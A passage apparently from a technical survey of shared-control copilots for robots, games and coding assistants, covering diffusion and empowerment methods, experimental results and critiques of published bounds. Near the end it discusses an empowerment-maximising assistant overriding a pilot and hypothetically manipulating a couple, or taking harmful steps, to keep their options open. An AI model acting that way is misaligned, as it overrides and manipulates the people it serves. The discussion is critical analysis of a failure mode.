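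A diffusion copilot proposes the action by shifting the user's command toward what an expert would do in the same situation. McMahan and colleagues stress that their test has no setting to tune, whereas Reddy and colleagues' method has a tolerance. The copilot does have a setting, the noise fraction ρ, which McMahan and colleagues set to 0.2.

Computing the values Q_g takes much more information than Schaff and Walter's method does. McMahan and colleagues first train an expert program in simulation for up to 3 million steps, giving it the goal and the full reward. The expert supplies the values for the test and 10 million examples, with the goals removed, for training the diffusion copilot. The finished copilot isn't given the goal of the current flight, but its training depends on a reward function for every goal. Its designers must therefore supply information similar to what Javdani and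 colleagues' copilot requires, although their copilot uses it to veto bad commands and Javdani and colleagues' uses it to act on a guess about the goal.

### Results of selective replacement

Eight people with no experience of the game played Lunar Lander with two joysticks. Each played 90 episodes alone, 90 with the diffusion copilot setting every action, and 90 with selective replacement. The conditions alternated in blocks of 30 episodes, and the players did not know which was active. The landing pad appeared at one of nine positions.

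| Outcome | Alone | Constant copilot | Selective replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landed on the pad | 14.0% | 68.2% | 91.7% |
| Crashed or left the screen | 85.8% | 3.6% | 8.2% |
| Ran out of time | 0.0% | 13.8% | 0.1% |
| Landed elsewhere | 0.2% | 14.4% | 0.0% |

The constant copilot had fewer than half as many crashes as selective replacement. But more than a quarter of its flights ended with the craft still in the air or on the wrong ground, and selective replacement almost eliminated both problems. Players also found selective replacement easier and felt more in control with it. Selective replacement produced 23 more correct landings per 100 flights but also about five more crashes, so whether it is better overall depends on how bad a crash is, as with Reddy and colleagues' copilot.

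Most replacements came at the start of an episode, when the game gives the craft a random push, and just before touchdown. At those moments, an action that keeps the craft upright and slow is better whichever of the nine pads is the target. In between, when the player is choosing where to go, the best action depends on the target, so the copilot usually leaves the player's command unchanged.

Simulated pilots gave similar results. The noisy pilot landed correctly in 21% of episodes alone, 75% with the constant copilot and 83% with selective replacement. For the laggy pilot, the figures were 61%, 92% and 100%. An expert pilot succeeded in every episode, both alone and with selective replacement, but in only 93.3% with the constant copilot. Tan and colleagues' copilot, which is penalized for intervening, reached 58% with the noisy pilot and 76% with the laggy one. Selective replacement reached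 83% and 96% when it used the same kind of network for its proposals.

The difference was larger in Reacher, a simulated two-jointed arm that has to touch targets anywhere within its reach. The noisy pilot hit 1.6 targets a minute alone and 3.3 with selective replacement. With the constant copilot, it hit none, and an expert pilot dropped from 18.8 to zero. McMahan and colleagues suggest that the copilot couldn't infer the target's exact position from the commands. Selective replacement limits the damage from such a copilot because it blocks proposals that are worse for any listed goal.

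They also tested the method with the wrong list of goals. In one version, the copilot treated the positions the arm might reach next as the possible goals. The noisy pilot still improved, to 2.9 targets a minute, but the expert dropped slightly, from 18.8 to 18.0. In another, the values came from an expert trained with only five target positions, and the noisy pilot reached 2.4 targets a minute. A rough list therefore seems good enough to correct random movements, though it gives less protection to a user who was already doing well.

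### What the guarantee covers

McMahan and colleagues also prove that assistance does not reduce the pilot's total reward if the pilot's commands are close to the best available. If the commands are close to the worst available, the theorem guarantees that the pilot and copilot together earn at least as much as the copilot would alone. Most people who need a copilot fall between these two cases.

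For those people, the paper has a general bound with a penalty term:

J(assisted) ≥ J(alone) − κM (γ/(1 − γ))² Δ

Here κ is a weighted intervention rate, M is the gap between the largest and smallest reward for a single step, and Δ measures how much the pilot's and the copilot's choices differ. Suppose γ is 0.99, κ is 0.1 and Δ is 1. The penalty is then 0.1 × 99² × M, or about 980M. But the total rewards from any two ways of flying can differ by at most M/(1 − γ), which is 100M. The bound would hold even if the assistance were as harmful as possible, so it is no safeguard for a typical user.

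The theorem's proof is flawed in the half about poor pilots. When the copilot doesn't intervene, the command is only guaranteed to be at least as good as the copilot's action for at least one goal, but the proof assumes this holds for every goal.

The two-pad drone shows the difference. Suppose that the drone can't cut its motors, and that the user wants the left pad but presses "right", the worst action for that goal. If the copilot proposes "left", that action is better for one goal but worse for the other, so the drone moves right. A user who keeps doing this will never land on the left pad, while the copilot acting alone might. The guarantee requires commands that are worse than the copilot's for every goal, in which case the copilot replaces every command and is in effect flying alone.

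The values also rest on the assumption that the expert takes over at the next step. Suppose both pads lie beyond a wall with a narrow gap. Flying through the gap is worth 9 to an expert, and the open way round is worth 8.1. A novice chooses the open way, and the copilot replaces this command because the gap has the higher value for both pads. The novice then has to fly through the gap, even though its value of 9 was calculated for an expert. The copilot can still replace later commands that would hit the wall, so the real danger depends on how well the copilot handles the gap.

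One part of the argument holds for every pilot, namely that the executed action is at least as good as the command for each goal on the list, assuming the expert's values are correct and the expert acts from then on. That is a reasonable basis for a design, and the tests with people support it better than the theorem does.

### Keeping a margin of safety at speed

Schaff and Walter's floor limits average losses, so it can still allow a failure in a single flight or lap. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) instead applies a requirement at every step. Its copilot is a safety filter for a racing simulator and, like Schaff and Walter's, needs no model of the vehicle. The filter learns a safety value that measures distance from failure and does not reward speed.

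The margin in a state is the distance to the edge of the track or to the nearest car, whichever is smaller, and a negative margin is a failure. The safety value of an action is the smallest margin that will occur if the driver takes that action now and the car is then driven as safely as possible:

Q(s, a) = min{margin(s), max Q(s′, a′)}

If V(s) is the highest safety value available in the current state, the filter executes the action closest to the driver's, among those that satisfy

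Q(s, a) ≥ c V(s)

The constant *c* is between 0 and 1, and Oh and colleagues set it at 0.7. If the best available margin is 10 metres, an action has to preserve at least 7, so the driver can give up 3 metres in one step. If the best is 1 metre, the driver can give up only 30 centimetres. Because the allowed loss shrinks with the margin, corrections start early and build gradually.

This is close to Reddy and colleagues' rule, with *c* in place of 1 − α. The main difference is that zero always means failure here, so a single terrible option can't loosen the test as it can in their rule.

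If the safety values were exact, a car that started in a safe state would stay safe, because the safest action would always pass the test. But a neural network only approximates these values, which made safety unsatisfactory when the filter searched all possible actions for the closest acceptable one. Oh and colleagues therefore restrict the search to 2,000 points on the line between the driver's action and the program's estimate of the safest action. Each point is a weighted average of the two, so the filter blends them with the smallest weight *w* that passes the test. A smaller acceptable correction may exist off the line. Unlike ordinary blending, this method checks the average before executing it.

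An experiment compared this filter with a last-resort filter, which does nothing until the car is about to reach a point of no return and then takes over completely. The 83 participants drove on a simulated Silverstone circuit in three groups: 29 with the new filter, 29 with the last-resort filter, and 25 with neither. Everyone drove for five minutes without help, then ten in their group's condition, then five more without help.

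Drivers with the new filter had almost no failures. They left the track significantly less often than unassisted drivers, but the reduction in collisions was not significant. The new filter changed the driver's input more often than the last-resort filter did (30.3% of the time, compared with 19.7%), but its changes were smaller, averaging 0.184 compared with 0.305 on controls that run from −1 to 1. Drivers felt significantly more in control with the new filter than with the last-resort filter, and their sense of control did not differ significantly from that of unassisted drivers.

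For these drivers, many small corrections were less intrusive than fewer large ones. Both filters used the same safety values and showed the driver the same kind of arrows for each correction, so the comparison is fair in those respects. But the size, timing and smoothness of the corrections all changed together, so it doesn't show that frequency is unimportant.

Neither filter made people significantly faster. Both assisted groups were slower in their final laps, after the help ended, while the unassisted group kept improving. People may have come to rely on the filter, but the difference was not statistically significant.

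### What a shared requirement leaves out

A copilot that only prevents failures common to all goals doesn't favor one safe destination over another. If a drone user confuses the left and right buttons, Schaff and Walter's copilot may keep the drone level as it flies to the wrong pad. McMahan and colleagues' copilot would allow the mistaken command because it suits someone else's goal. Reddy and colleagues' network could learn to correct the mix-up, but only from the scores that this approach was designed to avoid.

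Designers also have to find requirements that are common to all goals. Penalizing speed and tilt makes sense for landing, but a drone has to tilt and pick up speed to reach a distant target, which may be why Schaff and Walter's copilots left so many drones short of the target. The conflict is sharper in racing. A filter required to avoid a collision whatever the other driver did would never let anyone overtake, because a hostile driver can always swerve into a car alongside. Oh and colleagues instead trained their filter against ordinary opponents, giving up the guarantee of avoiding collisions with hostile ones.

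If all users want the same result, designers can include that result in the requirement. Sha and colleagues do this with their copilot for assembly tasks. Their training reward adds 30 points for success and subtracts 50 for dropping the part early. It also penalizes large or abrupt corrections with a fixed weight, whereas Schaff and Walter would adjust the weight λ to meet a required minimum.

The success signal lets the copilot finish parts of the task. Sha and colleagues told participants to concentrate on large, rough movements, because the copilot would complete an insertion once the part was close and would amplify their turns of the nut. In simulated nut threading, the pilot that replays recorded commands scored 0.16 out of 1 alone and 0.81 with the copilot. The copilot slightly lowered scores where pilots were already doing well, with the laggy pilot's score on the peg task falling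 from 0.94 to 0.92.

There is less evidence from people for the nut than for the other parts. The improvement of up to 30% mentioned earlier comes from four experienced operators, who each did five trials with the copilot and five without. Another result suggests that the copilot improved how people moved as well as how often they succeeded. When Sha and colleagues repeated their comparison of autonomous controllers, training each on the same number of successful recordings, the one that learned from assisted recordings inserted the gear in 9 of 20 trials and the other in none.

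This only works if everyone who picks up the gear wants it on its shaft. Someone who wanted to hold the gear near the shaft to check its size would probably have to fight the correction.

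## Moving commands toward demonstrated behaviour

A copilot can learn from recordings of experts without using rewards. It estimates how likely an expert would be to take an action in the same situation, rather than how valuable the action is. The recordings have to be good and varied. Yoneda and colleagues assume that whatever the user intends has some probability of appearing in them.

Because the copilot won't know the user's goal, the goal is deleted from every recording before training. The same situation then appears with conflicting actions. When a spacecraft is above the middle of the screen, some recordings go left and others right, with no goal in the data to account for the difference. A network trained to give one best answer would learn the average of the two, and Yoneda (2024), in *Generative Modeling Perspective for Control and Reasoning in Robotics*, points out that the average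 of a left and a right swerve can lead straight into an obstacle. A diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, avoids this because it learns the whole range of expert actions and produces one at a time.

### Adding noise to a command, then removing it

The program adds random noise to an expert's action and trains the network to predict that noise from the noisy action, the state and the noise level. Removing the predicted noise moves an action toward those that experts took. A diffusion model normally starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps, in this case 50, to produce a random expert action.

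To assist a user, the copilot starts from the command instead. The noise fraction ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how many of the 50 steps it uses. With ρ at 0.4, the copilot adds 20 steps' worth of noise to the command, removes it again in 20 steps, and executes the result. The noisy command is

ã = √ᾱ a_h + √(1 − ᾱ) ε

where ε is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and ᾱ falls from 1 to almost 0 as ρ rises. If ᾱ is 0.64, for example, a command of 0.5 becomes 0.4 plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.6.

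Moderate noise hides the small differences between a clumsy command and an expert's action, but preserves large ones, such as left versus right. Denoising then fills in the details as an expert would. With ρ at 0, the copilot adds no noise and executes the command unchanged. With ρ at 1, the noise erases almost all of the command, so the copilot flies like an expert with a randomly chosen goal.

Yoneda and colleagues also give a bound on how far the executed action *a* can be from the command. It comes from SDEdit, a method by Meng and coauthors for turning rough sketches into realistic images. With probability at least 1 − δ,

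‖a − a_h‖² ≤ σ² (Cσ² + d + 2√(−d ln δ) − 2 ln δ)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the added noise, *d* is the number of controls, and C is a constant that depends on how large the network's noise predictions can be. Suppose there are two controls, each running from −1 to 1, C is 1, and the bound should hold 95% of the time. If σ is 0.1, the action stays within 0.36 of the command. If σ is 0.5, the limit is 1.8. If σ is 1, the limit is 3.7, but the two most distant actions are only 2.8 apart, so the bound rules out nothing. Meng and coauthors also derived the bound for a process that adds noise without shrinking the command, but this copilot also shrinks it. The bound explains why a larger ρ allows larger changes, but it is a weak safeguard in practice.

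### Results with partial noising

Yoneda and colleagues tested the copilot in Lunar Lander, with ρ at 0.4, and in a simulated task where a robot arm pushes a block into one of two zones, with ρ at 0.2. The table shows the percentage of episodes in which each simulated pilot reached the correct goal.

| Pilot | Lander, alone | Lander, with copilot | Block, alone | Block, with copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
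| Noisy | 20.7 | 68.0 | 62.3 | 75.7 |
| Laggy | 21.3 | 75.0 | 42.0 | 74.3 |
| Always commands zero | 0.0 | 27.0 | 0.0 | 40.7 |
| Random | 0.0 | 25.0 | 0.0 | 16.3 |
| Expert | 77.7 | 78.7 | 99.0 | 94.7 |

The pilot that always commands zero gives the copilot no information about the goal. With this pilot, the copilot pushed the block into the correct zone 41% of the time in the block task and into the wrong one about 53% of the time. The noisy and laggy pilots did far better, so the copilot must have been using their commands.

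As ρ increased, success rates rose and then fell. In a simpler task with a left and a right goal, a pilot who wanted the left one reached it in two of ten attempts without assistance and in most attempts with a moderate ρ. With ρ close to 1, the attempts split evenly between the two goals.

People benefited less than the simulated pilots. Seventeen participants landed correctly in 1.8% of episodes when flying alone and 32.4% with the copilot. They still crashed or left the screen in 61% of assisted episodes. In a variant where they had to reach a point in the air, success rose from 17.1% to 34.7%. Fourteen others used a real robot arm to place a disk on one of two posts. With assistance, their success rate rose from 89% to 100%, and they needed about a third fewer steps.

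The copilot was trained without pilots, so it could not be harmed by a badly simulated user, as some of Sha and colleagues' copilots were. But the lander and block recordings came from expert programs that were given the goal and a reward function and trained by reinforcement learning.

### Limiting distance and limiting loss

The noise fraction ρ and the tolerance α from Reddy and colleagues both control the trade-off between staying close to the user's command and choosing a high-value action. The tolerance limits how much value the copilot may give up, however far it must move the command to stay within that limit, whereas the noise fraction limits how far the copilot is likely to move the command but not how much value the action may lose.

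Suppose a drone is flying toward a tree, and the user sets its sideways speed from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right). A speed of 0.5 or more in either direction clears the tree, and all these speeds are equally good. The experts in the recordings always swerved at full sideways speed.

If the user commands 0.6, the tolerance rule executes it unchanged because no action is better. The diffusion copilot moves it toward 1 because no expert swerved that gently. If the user commands 0.1, the tolerance rule discards every speed that hits the tree, as long as α is below 1, and executes 0.5. With a small ρ, the diffusion copilot might raise the speed only to 0.3, which would still hit the tree. With a large ρ, the drone would swerve at full speed, but possibly to the left.

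The tolerance rule does better here because its values are correct. If every swerve to the right were wrongly valued as a crash, the rule would change a command of 1 to −0.5. A small ρ would make that change very unlikely. A designer has reason to limit loss if they trust the values more than the user, and to limit distance if they trust the user more.

Neither setting is easy to choose. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Improving Robotic Generalist Policies via Flow Reversal Steering* that methods based on partial noising are highly sensitive to the amount of noise. Their alternative runs a rough command backward through the network to find the noise that would have produced it, then runs that noise forward again. In theory this returns the original command, but with only ten steps in each direction, small errors tend to move the result toward the network's usual actions.

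### One step instead of many

Removing noise in many steps is slow, so *FlashBack* uses a consistency model, which does it in one. The researchers first train an ordinary diffusion model as a teacher. Its denoising steps trace a path from a noisy action to a clean one. A second network, the student, learns to give the same output for any two neighbouring points on that path, so it can go from any point directly to the clean action.

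This copilot treats the command as an expert action that is already noisy, and adds no noise of its own. A setting similar to ρ determines how much noise it assumes. In one variant, the copilot also predicts where the command would take the machine next and uses that direction to help infer what the user wants.

The researchers compared the basic version with Yoneda and colleagues' method in Lunar Lander and two simulated insertion tasks, one using a peg with 1 cm of clearance and the other a charger plug with 0.5 mm. The table shows success rates in percent.

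| Task and pilot | Alone | Diffusion copilot | One-step copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lander, laggy | 40.0 | 75.7 | 87.7 |
| Lander, noisy | 26.0 | 55.7 | 85.0 |
| Lander, slow | 75.3 | 92.7 | 80.3 |
| Peg, laggy | 39.3 | 55.0 | 56.3 |
| Peg, noisy | 24.0 | 28.3 | 71.7 |
| Charger, laggy | 22.0 | 0.0 | 29.0 |
| Charger, noisy | 17.0 | 0.0 | 36.7 |

In Lunar Lander, the one-step copilot took 0.9 to 1.9 milliseconds per action, and the diffusion copilot took 10 to 19. A game that runs at 50 steps a second allows 20 milliseconds per step, so even the diffusion copilot could just about keep up. For these tasks, the one-step copilot's gain in success matters more than its gain in speed, although the diffusion copilot was clearly better for the slow pilot, which makes the right movements too weakly.

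The charger result partly reflects how hard the diffusion copilot is to tune. The researchers tried ten noise schedules, and none produced a success. The lander comparison also provides little evidence about hidden goals, because the landing pad in this version never moves.

Ten people then inserted pegs with a real robot arm, which they could see only through a side camera. With the variant that predicts the next state, they succeeded in 83.3% of trials, compared with 66.7% when controlling the arm alone, and took about four seconds less. The researchers left out the diffusion copilot because they couldn't find settings that worked.

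### Blending with a large pretrained policy

Each of these copilots learns one task. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a much larger network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Because it is trained on recordings of many tasks, it can generate likely expert actions for new ones. The instruction specifies part of the user's goal. Three systems from June 2026 use the same VLA, π0.5, without training it further for shared control.

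SAPS, the blending system by Zhou and colleagues, combines the VLA's final action with the user's command. When the user is idle, the VLA has full control. When the user steers, SAPS sets the blending weight *w*, the copilot's share, in one of three ways. "Takeover" sets it to 0, equal blending sets it to 0.5, and the third method bases it on how far the two directions agree:

w = 1 / (1 + exp(−6 cos θ))

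where θ is the angle between the command and the VLA's action. If they point the same way, *w* is 0.998 and the VLA does nearly all the work. At right angles *w* is 0.5, and if they are opposed it is 0.002, so a user can always pull the robot back.

Fourteen people tried SAPS in simulation, placing cups on plates and objects in drawers. Thirteen of them also used a real robot arm to stack cups and take a pen out of a cup.

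| | VLA alone | User alone | Agreement | Equal blend | Takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success in simulation (%) | 8.3 | 44.0 | 75.0 | 44.0 | 65.5 |
| Success on the real arm (%) | 8.3 | 34.5 | 67.2 | 64.3 | 77.4 |
| Time spent steering the real arm (%) | 0 | 100 | 43.0 | 45.4 | 44.3 |

The VLA almost always failed alone, but with its help people succeeded roughly twice as often on the real arm while steering less than half the time. Takeover, which never alters a command, did best there. Much of the benefit must therefore come from letting the user and the VLA take turns, as in Reddy and colleagues' drone study, rather than from improving the user's commands.

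Zhou and colleagues also tested a man with quadriplegia who was very experienced at controlling robots. On the real arm, he succeeded as often with SAPS as without it and finished 15.5% faster, but he found using SAPS more work and preferred to steer by himself.

### Steering while the policy generates its action

SAPS receives only the VLA's finished action, so it can average a swerve to the left with one to the right. A copilot can avoid this by using the command while the VLA is still generating the action. *FlashBack* describes an earlier diffusion system, DexterityGen, which guides generation toward the user's motion instead of partially noising the command.

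Song, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Assistron*, apply Bayes' rule to actions instead of goals:

p(a | a_h) ∝ p(a_h | a) p(a)

The VLA supplies p(a), the probability of each action before the user steers. The other factor treats the command as a noisy measurement of the action the user intended. If the VLA's likely actions form a single cluster, the result is close to a weighted average, as in blending. If they form two clusters, such as a left and a right swerve, the command mostly determines which cluster the action comes from.

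π0.5 generates actions by flow matching, a relative of diffusion that starts from random noise and moves it along a smooth path to an action. Assistron adds a push toward the command at every step of this path. A setting for how noisy the command is controls the strength of the push.

The user first says what to do, and the VLA makes the large movements. When the wrist camera shows an object within reach and the VLA is about to open or close the gripper, the system hands over to the user, who steers the VLA with a joystick. Song and colleagues chose these moments because the VLA often attempts the right task but misses the object by a small distance. Users can also step in at any other time.

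Seventeen novices rearranged a table to match a photograph, which took five steps such as opening a drawer and putting a pen in a cup. They completed 91.3% of the steps with Assistron, 96.3% with the joystick alone, and 13.7% when they could only give the VLA spoken instructions. Assistron was also slightly slower than the joystick, at 325 seconds compared with 306, but it required less effort. Participants were active for 56.5% of the time, including time spent speaking, and reported much less mental and physical work, but they trusted Assistron less than the joystick.

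Partial noising worked badly with this VLA. At each time step π0.5 generates 32 numbers, but a command supplies only the eight that control the robot. When Song and colleagues filled in the other 24 with random noise, the arm moved erratically. Guiding the whole process instead reduced the arm's typical acceleration by a factor of four.

*Flow Control* (Kao, Chan and Wang, 2026) uses a simpler method that needs no noise fraction. It starts the path from the user's command instead of random noise. Diffusion would gradually erase the command by adding fresh noise at every step, but flow matching adds none, so the command continues to influence the result. Sixteen people used the method to steer the arm with six directional keys. They put the red marker in a bowl in 99.4% of trials, compared with 53.3% for the VLA alone, and stacked three cups in 87.7%, compared with 48.0%.

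### When the demonstrations are a poor guide

A user who flies badly soon reaches states that no expert visited, where the network has no expert actions to imitate. Yoneda and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no component to handle this, but suggest that the omission did little harm in their tests because each correction leads back toward familiar states. That helps only if the first corrections are good. When Zhou and colleagues moved an object at least 15 cm from its usual place, the VLA succeeded 22.9% of the time alone and 94.4% of the time when its actions were blended equally with an expert user's. Here the user was correcting the copilot, which is possible only if the copilot leaves the user enough control.

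Rare goals are harder to handle, because the copilot can correct them as if they were errors. Suppose that nine in ten experts passed the tree on the right, at a speed of 1, and the rest on the left, at −1. The user has seen a wire on the right and commands −0.5. If the assumed noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, this command is e⁴, or about 55, times as likely from a user who intends to go left as from one who intends to go right. That outweighs the nine-to-one preference for the right, so the drone goes left. If the assumed standard deviation is 1, the ratio is only 2.7, which is too small to outweigh the preference, and the drone swerves right, into the wire.

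*FlashBack* describes its copilot as moving each command to the nearest expert action, but even a perfectly trained version would fail to move a command of −0.5 to the left swerve, which is the nearest one. The copilot has no explicit list of goals, but the expert recordings implicitly supply one, along with a starting probability for each goal that depends on how often experts pursued it.

Kao and colleagues measured the VLA's preference between two identical blocks placed at equal distances from a hole. When told to "put the block in the hole", it chose the right-hand block 85% of the time. A constant push to the left from the start made it choose the left-hand block in nearly every trial, so users can overcome a preference if they act early. The same push succeeded only 60% of the time when it began one second into the movement. After three seconds, the researchers had to alter eight of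 the ten generation steps to make the arm change course every time, which risks producing actions unlike any in the recordings. A user got the correct block in 67% of trials when five blocks were touching, compared with 100% when the blocks were 4 cm apart.

The same resistance can be useful. The leftward command continued while the arm carried the left-hand block right to the hole, and the VLA correctly ignored it. But the copilot can't tell from the command alone whether a user is making a mistake or has changed their mind. Song and colleagues suggest detecting commands outside the VLA's usual range and returning full control to the user, but a clumsy command would also trigger this handover.

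Recordings also reflect the habits of whoever made them. When the task was to reach a point in the air, Yoneda and colleagues' expert often flew fast and straight at targets near the edge of the screen. An assisted pilot who missed at that speed was likely to leave the screen, which may be why more denoising did not always reduce failures in this task. A cautious user would have had good reason to approach slowly. *FlashBack* notes that training on very consistent experts may make a copilot reject movements that are safe but unconventional, while more varied recordings make it harder to tell skill from accident.

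## Helping by widening what the user can do

A copilot can also try to give the user's actions more influence over what happens next, without inferring the user's goal. For example, a robot that clears a blocked hallway helps a person go wherever they like, even if it has no estimate of their destination.

Empowerment is a measure of this influence. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv defined it in 2005 as the most information that a person's actions can carry about a later state:

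Emp(s) = max I(A; S′ | s), where I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)

A is the person's action or series of actions, S′ is the state afterwards, and H is uncertainty in bits (a fair coin toss has one bit). The information I is how much learning A reduces uncertainty about S′. The maximum is over every way of choosing among the actions, so it doesn't depend on what the person wants or usually does.

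Suppose a person stands in a corridor with three doors and can try any door or stay put. If only one door is open, they can end up in two places, the corridor or the room, so their empowerment is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If all three are open, they can end up in four places, which gives 2 bits. If all three are open but two lead to the same room, they can end up in only three places, which gives log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. If a moving floor carries them into a random room, their empowerment is zero because their action has no effect on where they end up.

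### Adding empowerment to a copilot's reward

Du and colleagues add empowerment to the rest of the copilot's reward, with a coefficient *c* that sets its weight:

R = R_original + c × Emp(s)

The first test used a small grid where blocks surrounded a simulated person and only the robot could move them. With the person in the centre, a robot that maximised empowerment freed them to reach their goal in all 100 trials, taking 4.8 steps on average. A robot that inferred the goal also succeeded every time when it chose between two candidates and one was correct, and it averaged 2.6 steps. Its success rate fell to 55% when the real goal was missing from its list, and to 50% when every space was a candidate. In the failures, the robot put a block on the real goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the robot no further evidence about the goal, so it never moved the block.

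Calculating empowerment is too slow for a game like Lunar Lander, so Du and colleagues use a faster stand-in. At each state, the program simulates ten series of random actions and takes the variance of the lander's final positions. This measures how spread out the outcomes are rather than how many there are. If a person can reach two places 10 metres apart, the variance is 25 and the empowerment is 1 bit. If they can reach three places spaced 1 metre apart, the variance falls to 0.67 but the empowerment rises to 1.58 bits. The variance also combines the user's influence with random disturbances, so the stand-in works only if these disturbances are small and similar everywhere.

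The Lunar Lander copilot still trained on a reward for landing at the right site, so the experiment tested empowerment as an addition to the task reward, not as a replacement for it. The copilot couldn't see which site was right, but it received the pilot's last 20 commands. The table shows the percentage of correct landings with simulated pilots.

| Pilot | Alone | Copilot without empowerment | Copilot with empowerment |
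|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0 | 5.9 | 9.7 |
| Laggy | 11.9 | 38.4 | 37.3 |
| Noisy | 11.6 | 8.5 | 30.7 |
| Sensor | 0 | 2.8 | 10.8 |

The extra term helped the noisy pilot most and did not help the laggy pilot. Du and colleagues chose the term's coefficient, 0.001, after trying values from 0.00001 to 10. The other copilot had no such setting to tune, so the comparison somewhat favors empowerment.

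Twenty people then played 50 episodes with each copilot. They landed correctly 33% of the time with the empowerment term and 17% without it (p < 0.0001), and they found parts of the task easier with it. Their comments suggest that the empowerment copilot made the craft steadier and slower but gave them less control over the side thrusters. The study had no condition without a copilot, so it doesn't show how much either one helped. It also didn't compare empowerment with a simple penalty for speed and tilt, which might have steadied the craft just as well.

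### Estimating the user's actual influence

A person may have many options they would never use. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* therefore replaces the maximum in the definition with the user's actual behaviour, and calls the result effective empowerment. If all three doors are open but the person only ever picks room 1 or room 2, with equal probability, their effective empowerment is 1 bit, and closing the third door wouldn't change it.

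To estimate this quantity, the researchers train networks to match each situation with a state that really followed it, picking it out from states that followed other situations. They do this once with the user's command as an input and once without it. The difference between the two scores estimates

log [P(s⁺ | s, a_c, a_h) / P(s⁺ | s, a_c)]

where *s⁺* is a state some random number of steps later and *a_c* is the copilot's action. In the corridor with three open doors, suppose the person uses all four options equally. Knowing the command raises the probability of the place they end up in from ¼ to 1, and log₂ 4 is 2 bits, as before. With one open door and two equally likely outcomes, the probability rises from ½ to 1, which gives 1 bit. The copilot uses this estimate as its reward and learns by trial and error, without a model of what each action does.

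The paper's theorem connects effective empowerment to the user's own reward:

√Emp ≤ (β/e) J

Here Emp is the discounted total of effective empowerment, and J is the user's average total reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Raising empowerment therefore raises a lower bound on J. The theorem assumes that users are noisily rational with coefficient β, that their possible reward functions are uniformly distributed, that every state is reachable, and that the horizon is long enough. Over a long horizon, the direct effect of one command fades, leaving the information it carries about the user's reward function. A noisily rational user's commands carry such information only when the choice affects their reward.

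One step of the proof limits the information in a command to (βJ/e)², but this limit fails in simple cases. In the earlier two-button example, if the correct button is worth 1, the wrong one is worth 0 and β is 1, then J is 0.73 and the limit is 0.072. The command carries 0.111, measured with natural logarithms as in the theorem. For a single choice, a looser limit of βJ holds, so there is still some connection between influence and reward.

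The experiments used Du and colleagues' grid with more blocks, and Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. With two blocks, the new method did about as well as Du and colleagues' method. With more blocks, the new method earned much higher rewards, while the older one did worse than a robot that moved at random. In Overcooked, the partner was a neural network that imitated people. The table shows the average reward in three kitchens.

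| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | Du and colleagues' method | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

Effective empowerment gained between 21% and 40% over the random assistant, which is the fairer comparison because it matched or beat the other two methods almost everywhere. No people took part in the experiments. The copilot also has to observe the user's actions, which is easy when the user has a joystick but harder when they are walking around a kitchen.

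### Language-model assistants

When a coding assistant suggests a long stretch of code, it can start well and then make a decision the programmer should have made. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) train an assistant to write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a real choice.

The method cuts existing programs at random points. A language model estimates how likely the following text is, and the assistant learns to produce the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and the next four words have probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.5. The first three together have a probability of 0.88, and all four have 0.44, so the assistant learns to write three words and leave the fourth to the programmer.

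The reasoning is that a person who types predictable text has little influence over the program. Predictability does limit empowerment, because an action that anyone could have guessed carries no information. But an unpredictable action may also have little influence. For example, a variable's name is hard to guess but has little effect on what the program does, so this assistant may stop for trivial choices as well as important ones.

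In tests on 554 programming problems, a language model played the programmer. Training the smallest Llama assistant for empowerment gave more than double the success rate of the best alternative. Eighteen people then tried that assistant and an untrained version limited to 20 tokens (word fragments) per suggestion. They preferred the trained one 78% of the time (p = 0.015). They accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the untrained version's, and deleted fewer of the characters they had accepted from it.

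The trained assistant also made fewer suggestions, and they were about half as long, so people may have liked being interrupted less. Ellis and colleagues used a threshold of about 0.06 for this study, compared with 0.8 in the simulations. A threshold that low allows continuations that are far from obvious, so it is harder to credit the result to the assistant leaving decisions to the user.

### A user with one goal

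The argument for empowerment averages over many possible goals, but a user may have only one at any moment. Suppose a robot has time either to widen door 1, which the user gets through 60% of the time, or to open doors 2 and 3. If all three rooms are equally likely to be the goal, widening door 1 gives a 33% chance of success and opening the others gives 87%. If 90% of users want room 1 and the rest are split evenly, widening gives 90% and opening gives 64%. A robot that maximises empowerment opens the other doors in both cases, because empowerment doesn't account for how likely each goal is.

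Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, objects to using such averages to measure how much power a particular person has lost to an AI adviser. That person has one set of preferences, so Oberman instead measures how good an outcome they can still guarantee, judged by those preferences. This describes the individual's loss better, but a copilot that doesn't know the preferences can't calculate it.

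Users may also have goals that reduce their options. A lander, for example, can reach fewer places once it has landed. Du and colleagues found that if the coefficient *c* was too high, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered. Zhao argues in an online comment on this result that a copilot focused only on empowerment can easily prevent people from reaching goals they value. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of a couple who have a child and can no longer travel as freely. An assistant that protected their options would try to talk such a couple out of having a child, or take more harmful steps to prevent it.

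A copilot that plans more than a few seconds ahead would have a reason to land rather than hover, because fuel runs out and a pilot who lands safely can fly again. But it would have no reason to prefer the user's pad to any other safe one. Planning further ahead would also do little for the couple, whose choice limits their travel for years.

Effective empowerment doesn't reward the copilot for options the user never takes, but it also fails to reward the copilot for helping a predictable user. If a user always heads for room 1, their effective empowerment is zero whatever the copilot does, so the copilot gains nothing by clearing their path.

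Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, change the measure itself. For each possible goal, they estimate the probability C that the person would attain it, allowing for mistakes and delay, and then define the person's power as

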